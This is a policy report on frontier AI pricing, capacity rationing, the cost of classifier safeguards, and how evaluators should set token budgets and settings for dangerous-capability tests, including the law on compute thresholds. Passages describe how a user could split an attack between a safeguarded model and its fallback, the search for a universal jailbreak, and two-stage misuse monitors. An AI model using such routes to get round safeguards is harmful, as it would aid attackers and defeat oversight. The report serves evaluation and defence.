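In September, the safeguards changed while the base price stayed at $10 and $50. Axios reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and about 60% less often on cybersecurity questions for some users. Improvements to the safeguards allowed these looser restrictions. The only price cut was for cached input, which wouldn't explain why the model could answer more biology questions.

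The clearest evidence comes from comparing Fable with Mythos. They are the same underlying model and cost the same per token, but Anthropic still limits Mythos to vetted organisations (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). Cost can't explain this difference in access. Serving few customers is inefficient, but that can't explain it either, because requests to the two versions could in principle share batches. Anthropic has instead widened access to Mythos through better vetting, extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and later opening verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

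In another interruption, Anthropic suspended both models after the June launch, which Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes to US government directives. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations once the government had approved it. An analyst who saw only that the models had disappeared might have blamed a lack of chips.

The rationing may not have ended. Anthropic now lists Pro among the plans with access to Fable 5.2, but Pro users could already buy access to Fable 5 with credits. A better sign of spare capacity would be whether the Pro subscription covers Fable 5.2 without credits, and up to what limit.

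### Why a lower price doesn't always mean a cheaper task

Token prices fell in November, but a task can still cost more if the model uses more tokens, as happened with Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.1, at maximum reasoning effort, cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 despite the 75% cut in the price of cached input.

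Since no price went up, the model must have used more tokens. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, provides data for a rough estimate of the increase. Reading cached text made up 67% of the cost of 8,002 coding turns with Fable 5. With that mix, the price cut should have halved the bill if token use had stayed the same, so a bill 20% higher would mean that token use had grown 2.4-fold. Artificial Analysis runs other kinds of tasks, so the growth in its tests may be quite different.

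The price cut also didn't help subscribers, who pay a flat fee and have usage limits. In September, paddo reported complaints from Max users that Fable 5.1 used up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. A company can cut its prices for developers while its subscribers get less work done before reaching their limits.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task for Fable 5.2. The cost can't be compared with Fable 5's $2.75 because Artificial Analysis replaced its set of tests between the two measurements.

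Costs within a single test are more informative. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports these costs from Anthropic's results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to add to a real software project.

| Model and reasoning effort | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | $6.72 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | $12.82 |
| Fable 5.2, maximum | $44.70 |

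The first two got nearly the same score, although Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token. This supports Anthropic's argument, reported by Axios in June, that a model with a higher price per token can cost less per task. Turning Fable up to maximum effort multiplied its cost by almost seven, yet it scored lower than at the second-highest setting. A more expensive model can also cost more per task. On CursorBench 3.2, another coding test, Fable 5 at maximum effort cost $17.32 per task, compared with $8.23 for Opus 5, and scored only half a percentage point higher.

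A high price per token is poor evidence that a model will stay a niche product. The cost of finishing a typical task at a sensible setting is a better guide, and customers can estimate it themselves.

### How OpenAI and Google release their models

Fable 5.2's launch price of $8 and $40 was 20% below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen. GPT-6 Astra was therefore priced at $10 and $50, the same as Fable 5.1. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2, as the earlier price list shows. Competition probably sets these prices, since two companies with different models and chips are unlikely to have identical costs. OpenAI also sells faster service through the fast and Ultrafast options described earlier, which are clear cases of sale at a high price, and offers the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

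Google announced its newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October and gave access first to selected cybersecurity defenders through a programme called Fairwind. According to Franzen, the release was still limited on 9 November, while developers in general could use Gemini 4 Argon. Choosing security specialists as the first users suggests concern about cyberattacks, but having few users would also save chips. The restricted release doesn't mean Carbon is more capable than anything on general sale, since it trails Fable 5.2 on most of the tests in Anthropic's own comparison.

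All three companies sell at least one top model to the public. They differ mainly in how they handle the most dangerous capabilities, which a price comparison alone would not show. Anthropic puts safeguards on one version and vets the users of the other, whereas Google began by limiting access to the whole model.

### Is the supply of tokens running out?

If demand for tokens outgrows supply across the industry, developers will have to ration more models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to serve a given model was growing about 3.4-fold a year. Two rough measures of use, the number of tokens Google processed and an estimate for all providers by the research group Exponential View, were growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would grow about 2.9-fold each year.

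When a shortage begins depends on how close demand already is to supply. Epoch AI puts potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The earlier estimate of supply, if all the world's GB200 and GB300 racks served Kimi K2.6, was 500 million to 20 billion. Combining these ranges with the growth rates gives the following waits before a shortage.

| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Shortage if demand is 200 million per second | Shortage if demand is 4 billion per second |
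|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | after 4.3 years | after 18 months |
| 25,000 | after 3.2 years | after 4 to 5 months |
| 128,000 | after 10 months | already eightfold |

The table compares supply at the end of 2025 with demand a few months later, but that gap matters little given the twentyfold uncertainty about demand. To get its range, Epoch AI assumes that all the software engineers who use AI daily, about 14 million people, use it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The low end is based on Meta's actual use. The high end is based on a report that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and it assumes they spend all of it on a cheap model. The low end seems more credible, at least for engineers, because it is based on actual use rather than a spending limit.

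Measured use was also well below capacity. Exponential View's estimate comes to about 5 billion tokens per second worldwide. If that includes input tokens, as Google's figure very likely does, the racks could have processed 13 to 36 times as many tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6. These racks provide only about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

The world had enough chips to serve everyone with a medium-sized model, but an individual developer could still run short. The largest closed models may need far more computing per token than Kimi K2.6, and training takes many of the chips. Chips are also unevenly spread, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. In the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30%. Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve all its customers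 with its biggest model, so it cut usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged off-peak use.

Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models and move everyday users to smaller models, which would keep improving.

### The price war of autumn 2026

Prices then fell. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two models halved costs for OpenAI's top business customers compared with earlier versions. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same day and said it cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. xAI had launched Grok 4.7 a day earlier, also advertising good performance for the price. DeepSeek's inexpensive V4.1 Flash had become the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. In November, Anthropic also cut the price of its largest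 public model.

This is weaker evidence against a simple version of Epoch AI's forecast than it seems. Epoch AI predicted the price of tokens from a model of fixed size, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Fable 5.2 is as large as Mythos Preview. Better hardware and software could also have cut costs faster than demand pushed prices up. Or the developers may have accepted lower profits, as Mills suggests when describing pressure on their margins.

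Cheaper tokens may also prolong the shortage. Mills cites a Citadel Securities report that found lower prices per token had led customers to use so many more tokens that total spending rose. If developers add chips more slowly than usage grows, they still have to limit use, even after cutting prices. The complaints about Fable 5.1's usage limits came three weeks before the September price cuts.

The prediction that most people would use smaller models has proved more accurate. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) estimates that mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability of the best models at a sixth of the cost. When smaller models are this good, a developer can keep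 its largest model on general sale and rely on price and advice to keep demand manageable.

Usage limits and peak-hour restrictions are better signs of a capacity shortage than list prices, because they show what customers can actually get. A developer that changes these restrictions often is probably close to its capacity.

### What safeguards add to the cost

Safeguards make a wider release possible, but they use chips. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

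In a 2025 paper on what it calls constitutional classifiers, Anthropic found that using an early version to check both the input and the output added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference. A developer with a fixed number of chips would therefore have to serve about 19% fewer requests, which is a serious loss during a shortage.

Newer designs avoid most of this overhead by checking in two stages. In Opus 5, a small probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the full exchange. If the second model takes a quarter as much computing as the answer, checking every request adds 25%. If the probe passes on only 3% of requests, the overhead is less than 1%, plus the tiny amount of computing the probe uses. A 2026 follow-up paper from Anthropic reported that a two-stage system took about forty times less computing than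 running one large classifier on every exchange.

A classifier of a given size also adds proportionally less computation as the main model grows. A classifier with 20 billion active parameters adds about 20% to the computation of a model with 100 billion, but only 1.5% to that of a model with 1.3 trillion. The expense of running classifiers is therefore a weak reason not to release a very large model.

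False alarms probably cost more. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users much more, since most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Developing the safeguards also took time. Anthropic said it spent the roughly two months between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5 improving them.

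### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may get more value from a model by using it than by selling it. Its researchers can use the model to write code, run experiments, produce training data, or teach a smaller model that is cheap enough to sell. Internal use also needs little hardware compared with a public service. In the earlier estimate, about eight racks were enough for 5,000 heavy users on the staff. Staff can wait longer for answers than customers can, and the developer can run much of their work while customers are asleep. Very long reasoning also makes more sense with few users, as the break-even calculation for training and inference showed.

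There is good evidence that developers use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before their release, the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. They also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. A developer may therefore have been using a model productively for weeks by the time it is released. The Mythos leak is a weaker example of internal use, because Anthropic said in March 2026 that early-access customers were already trying the model.

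Developers build other models only to train the ones they release. DeepSeek, for example, trained V4 using specialist models that customers can't use. This case is unusually well documented because DeepSeek published its method. A closed developer could train a model this way without outsiders knowing, and the resulting product might look like an ordinary small model.

Developers may keep such models unreleased for reasons other than the cost of serving them. A developer may still be testing a model for dangerous capabilities, waiting for safeguards, or trying to prevent copying. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, doubted this because Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks. Whether or not Kratsios was right, a developer worried about distillation has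 a reason to keep a model internal even if it would be cheap to serve.

Delays can also have causes unrelated to the model's price or abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on models after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had been rumoured to be planning an earlier release of Astra. A newer model may also make an older one pointless to launch.

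Cost is a more convincing explanation for withholding a model if the developer later releases the same model without new safeguards, after getting more chips or making the model more efficient. Releasing a smaller model instead is weaker evidence, because the smaller model could be both cheaper to run and less dangerous. To find out the reason while the model is still internal, a regulator would need to know how many chips the developer estimates a general release would take, how many it has available, and which safety tests are unfinished.

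## Deciding which settings to test and with how much computing

An evaluator testing a new model must choose which version to run and how many tokens to allow per attempt. Either choice can change the result enough to change a regulator's decision. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes a hypothetical model that solves 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt and 30% with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the 5% result might approve a general release they would have rejected after seeing the 30% result.

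### What counts as one model

Models with the same name can have different parameters. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker has to break into in many steps. Anyone who tested only the older version would have reported weaker results under the same name.

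More often, a developer sells one set of parameters as several products. Anthropic announced three forms of its June 2026 model, which differ in which model answers when a classifier flags a request.

| Product | Flagged cybersecurity requests | Flagged biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Mythos 5 for cyberdefenders | Mythos 5 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
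| The same model for approved biologists | Opus 4.8 answers | The model itself answers |

For its announcement, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests, and the model made no progress on the tasks. The product on sale sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so customers get answers to requests that the test blocked. A customer might get Fable 5 to do the parts of an attack that look harmless and Opus 4.8 to help with the rest. To find out how much of an attack the two models can complete together, an evaluator has to test the product with this fallback switched on and record which model answered each request.

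These tests also didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards, which Anthropic tested separately. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on any request, and didn't find one, though AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anyone who found one could use Fable 5 as if it were Mythos 5, so the results for Mythos 5 are the safest estimate of what a malicious user could do with Fable 5.

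It therefore makes sense to first test the version with the fewest safeguards, to learn what the model can do, and then test each product to see how much of that capability users can still access. If the developer later loosens its classifiers without changing the model, only the product tests need repeating.

The capability tests should use the strongest reasoning setting, which isn't always the highest, as Fable 5.2's FrontierCode scores showed. Evaluators could choose it by trying each setting on a dozen tasks, which takes little computing. Fast modes run the same model, so they don't need their own capability tests as long as the evaluator limits tokens. If the limit is in hours, a mode that writes 2.5 times as fast can produce 2.5 times as much output in the same test. Products that run several attempts in parallel and return one answer do need testing, because parallel attempts help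 a great deal on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others.

An analyst reading a system card should check whether each dangerous-capability result is reported with the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the reasoning effort, the tools, the token limit and the number of attempts. AISI reported in March 2026 that some organisations published their limits on tokens, turns, time or cost, but not consistently. If these limits are missing, a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that the test stopped too soon.

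### What a test costs

The maximum bill for a test is easy to calculate:

Cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token

A test with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt uses 5 billion tokens, which cost $50,000 at $10 per million. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the test costs $500,000. Running that larger test on two products at four effort levels each would cost $4 million, so an evaluator can't simply test everything at the highest limit.

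Actual costs can be far lower than the formula suggests. At a limit of 50 million tokens, the formula gives $500 per attempt, but AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Some runs succeed early and stop, and caching makes much of an agent's input cheap. The security company Irregular, which ran its own tests alongside AISI's, limited turns (the model's steps) instead of tokens. With a limit of 1,000 turns, its average cost per run was under $1 for easier tasks and up to $20 for most harder ones, with a few approaching $100.

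Fable 5.2's prices show how much the mix of tokens matters. Suppose an attempt uses 10 million tokens, of which 95% are cached input, 3% are new input and 2% are output. The cached input costs $1.90, the new input costs $3.00, including the charge for storing it for five minutes, and the output costs $8.00. The total is $12.90, compared with $100 if every token were charged at the rate for new input. Output accounts for over 60% of the total. A few pilot runs will give a better estimate of the average price per token than the price list. The budget also has to cover any other models that grade the answers and any experiments the agent runs.

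Repeated runs are worth paying for when success is rare. In its standard capture-the-flag tests, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, AISI averaged 10 runs for older models and five for newer ones. A model that solves a task once in 20 attempts on average has only a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five. An evaluator would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who can keep trying without getting caught will eventually succeed, so evaluators should plan many more than five runs for the few most dangerous tasks.

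### What larger budgets reveal

AISI's standard limit for these tests was 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In early 2026, AISI and Irregular checked what abilities tests with such limits miss. Each gave models from November 2025 and earlier much larger budgets on some of its private hacking tasks, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Runs that long contain more text than a model can read at once, so AISI used a tool that compacts the history during the run.

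Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while the older ones gained less. AISI warned that its samples were too small to measure the true success rates precisely.

AISI's longest test in this work is The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure every time. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, examined five models' results with up to 100 million tokens per run. Three models were still getting further when they reached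 the limit. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it couldn't do the later steps, and Mythos Preview with most of the steps done.

To see whether the pattern holds outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five other benchmarks. Each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

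| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain (points) | Still improving at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | No clear pattern |
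| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is less certain than it looks, because the test used only 12 problems and the gain amounts to less than one and a half of them. How much extra computing helps depends on the starting budget, so the small TerminalBench gain is compatible with AISI's July post, which says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table starts from 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, by which point the models had already made most of their gains.

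AISI also looked for a way to predict how many tokens a task needs. It compared the time a skilled person would take with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed, for 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. Longer tasks needed more tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.

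That rule is rough even by AISI's own numbers. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens grow with human time at an exponent of 1, an hour-long task needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so a few thousand becomes a few hundred thousand, not millions. The examples would fit better if the exponent described how task length grows with tokens. Either way, a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones a regulator worries about most.

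Token limits distort AISI's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. AISI says the longest task in that set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI also found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Someone tracking progress with low token limits would underestimate both how good the models are and how fast they are improving.

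Most of the improvement between model generations comes from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks they could compare and were more reliable on five, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model will need a smaller token budget than the last one.

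### Where more computing doesn't help

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The cause could be a lack of medical knowledge, which longer reasoning can't supply. It could also be the set-up, or a grading model that doesn't give better answers higher scores. McFadyen and colleagues couldn't tell which, so the result doesn't prove that these models had reached their limit in medicine.

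When the models could submit several answers, the share of HealthBench questions on which they passed a set score rose by 14 percentage points. But that figure counts the best answer in each run, and a real user wouldn't know which one that was. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

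Many runs ended well short of the limit. When the model received no feedback, more than 90% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because it kept repeating itself. Raising the limit would not have changed those runs, but a different prompt, better tools or a fresh start might have.

Feedback matters most where the model can use it to keep searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra attempts raised the model's score by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was right, but by only nine when it didn't. Whether to give feedback depends on the situation the test represents. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but someone asking an obscure scientific question usually has nobody to check the answer, so a test with feedback would overstate what they could get from the model.

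McFadyen and colleagues also split the same token budget among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only about three points. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. For long tasks, an evaluator with a limited budget should give each run enough tokens to finish before adding more runs.

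Older research found the same dependence on checking. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, a programming model that solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. It also cites *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which found that without an automatic check, the usual ways of picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred samples. AISI noted in March that METR's results on some software tasks may not show the continued gains AISI saw in hacking.

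### Extrapolating a score curve

An evaluator who can't run a test with a very large computing budget can try to predict the result from smaller ones. The usual method is to measure the score at several budgets, plot it against the logarithm of the budget and extend the line. METR describes two common shapes. In log-linear scaling, each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. In a power law, each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor. METR also warns that there may be no consistent relationship between score and budget.

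The choice of shape matters a great deal. AISI's hypothetical model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, and both shapes can pass exactly through those two points.

| Tokens per attempt | Log-linear | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 17% | 12% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% |
| 200 million | 41% | 65% |
| 500 million | 48% | over 100% |

With only two measurements, the evaluator can't tell whether the model would solve 41% or 65% of the tasks at 200 million tokens. A third measurement at 10 million would help, and it requires no new runs, because the evaluator can count how many of the 50-million-token runs succeeded within their first 10 million tokens. Neither curve can continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks, and the power law would exceed that before 500 million tokens.

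Extrapolating from smaller token budgets doesn't work when the only measure is whether a model completes a single long task. A model would have completed The Last Ones zero times at 1 million, 10 million and 20 million tokens, so any line through those points would predict zero at 100 million, even if the model could finish the task with that many. The evaluator can extrapolate from the number of steps completed instead, but the next step may be much harder than the previous one.

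A curve for a whole set of tasks looks smoother because each increase in budget lets the model solve a few more of them. Its shape therefore depends on the tasks in the set. If most take a person less than an hour, the curve will flatten once the model has solved them, even if a larger budget would let it solve day-long tasks too. The evaluator would have run out of hard tasks before finding the model's limit.

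It's also hard to tell when a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat if the gain over the last doubling of the budget was equivalent to less than one point per tenfold increase. On FrontierMath, with 12 problems and five runs each, a single success during that doubling adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase. One lucky run can therefore make a flat curve count as rising, so an evaluator should check how many successes came late as well as the slope.

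Reading the low end of the curve from long runs has a weakness too, because it could underestimate what someone on a small budget would get. METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget. With 2 million tokens to spend, it might skip the careful exploration it would do with 50 million, and succeed sooner. METR says nobody knows how big this effect is. A few separate short runs, with the agent told its limit, would show whether it matters for a particular test.

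AISI is working on methods to forecast the results of large runs from smaller ones. It is also working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that adding more tokens no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Until the forecasting methods exist, an extrapolation is a good reason to run a larger test, but not to declare a model safe.

### How long a result stays valid

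A capability that costs too much for most attackers today may soon be affordable. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Over about three years, the cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one example, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 answered hard science questions with 75% accuracy for 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that accuracy for 0.04 cents a question.

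The rate varies with the task and with how recently a model first reached the score.

| What Epoch AI measured | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games and puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A newly reached score | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The ageing effect may also explain part of the disagreement between studies, since estimates based on newly reached scores will be higher. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software.

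An evaluator can use these rates to estimate how quickly a test budget becomes outdated. If a hacking capability costs $1,000 per success when an evaluator discovers it, and the cost falls 13-fold a year, it would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. If the cost falls fivefold a year, it would cost $200 and then $40. Testing at ten times a typical attacker's budget therefore shows what that attacker could afford about 11 months later at the faster rate, or 17 months later at the slower one. None of Epoch AI's five benchmarks involves hacking or long agent tasks, so the rate for dangerous capabilities could be quite different.

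The price of any one model falls far more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked about 21,000 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. At that rate, an attacker who kept using the same model would still pay about $900 a year later for the $1,000 capability, so the big savings come from switching to newer models.

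Adjusted for quality, Zhu's prices fell by about half each year, a much smaller decline than 13-fold. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that reached a given score, whereas Zhu estimated how prices changed across the market for models of similar quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's adjusted rate by about two-thirds. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding if many customers choose models that reason at length while the cheapest way to reach a fixed score keeps getting cheaper. A cost-conscious attacker would look for the cheapest way, so Epoch AI's measure is more relevant to misuse.

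A regulator therefore doesn't need to retest an unchanged model every few months just because AI is getting cheaper, but it should check whether newer, cheaper models have reached the same capability. An unchanged model needs another test when better tools or ways of organising its work appear, or when users start running it with much larger budgets than the original test allowed.

### The largest affordable budget or a typical one

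A well-funded attacker can afford far more tokens than most evaluators allow. AISI's most expensive 50-million-token runs cost just under $60, or about $1.20 per million tokens if they used the full budget. At that price, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones costs $120, which many hobbyists could afford. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20 hours of work. A criminal group willing to spend $10,000 on one target could buy more than 8 billion tokens. The largest budget AISI mentions in any of this work is about 1 billion tokens, which a recent model used on MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing software from scratch.

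Evaluators cannot test at the largest budget anyone could afford. Running 100 tasks five times each, at up to $10,000 per attempt, could cost $5 million, and a government could spend much more than $10,000 on an important target. Evaluators therefore have to choose a realistic attacker and a spending limit for that attacker, and justify both choices.

There are also good reasons to test with ordinary budgets. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token limit partly to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the latest models solved so many of its shorter tasks that it couldn't calculate a time horizon. McFadyen and colleagues add that low budgets show what attackers with little money can do. There are many more of these attackers, so a capability that costs $5 in tokens poses a different problem for a regulator from one that costs $5,000.

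Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. This measure can help relate a test to what an attacker would pay. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a hard task and calculates the results at three spending limits.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
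| $2 | 2 | $199 | $100 |
| $10 | 20 | $920 | $46 |
| $50 | 25 | $4,020 | $161 |

An attacker who wants as many successes as possible for the money would stop each attempt at $10. AISI suggests that evaluators look for this low point in cost per success, to estimate capability well without overspending. But in this example, stopping there would miss five successes out of 25, and on a harder task it could miss all of them. Some attackers, such as a spy agency, may not care whether they pay $46 or $161. The low point is therefore useful for judging whether an attack would be profitable, but not whether it's possible.

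Evaluators should test for dangerous capabilities with the larger budget first. Underestimating a capability could lead a developer to release a model that helps people cause serious harm, and developers usually can't take back downloadable weights. The larger test also shows most of what a smaller one would have, as long as the evaluator records how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. A smaller test doesn't show what the model could do with more tokens. *The Inference Gap* similarly argues that safety assessments before release fail to describe what a model can do with extended reasoning when they use fixed budgets.

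Evaluators can save money by running the test in stages. In the earlier example, giving 100 tasks five attempts of 10 million tokens each costs at most $50,000. If 30 tasks remain unsolved, extending the attempts on those tasks to 100 million tokens adds at most $135,000. The total is at most $185,000, compared with $500,000 for giving every attempt the larger limit. This approach can miss improvements in reliability on tasks that the model has solved only once or twice, so the evaluator should also extend the failed attempts on the most dangerous of these tasks.

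Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the models that pose the greatest risks, asks developers to test a model both with the methods realistic misusers could apply to get the most out of it and in the way they expect customers to use it. The chapter lists the computing a model uses to answer as one of the settings for evaluators to adapt. Developers must also give their evaluation teams enough computing for long, parallel and repeated runs. The Code sets no number of tokens, so a developer could claim to meet it with 2.5 million per attempt or with 100 million. A regulator can test that claim by asking for the score at each budget, the number of successes that came near the limit, and the attacker whose spending the limit is meant to match.

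## Counting a model's computing against a legal threshold

The EU AI Act's duties to test for the gravest risks apply only to some models, usually identified by the total computing used to train them. The Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ in which computing must be counted, so even an analyst with full access to a developer's records can get different totals. For one small model worked through below, the total could be anywhere from 1.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

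None of the four laws counts the computing used to answer users after release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found the same gap in the UK's emerging code of practice and in a since-revoked US executive order. New York came closest to filling this gap. The first version of its law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to describe how they test whether running a model "with increased computational resources" could make it more dangerous, but the final version does not.

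### What each law adds up

Under the AI Act, computing counts toward the threshold if a developer uses it before deployment to make a model more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, reads that rule. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a provider must count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions.

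California counts the computing used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications toward its legal threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The final New York text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words.

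| Computing used for | EU | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The first large training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training text, including rejected drafts | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating training text that is public | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
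| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

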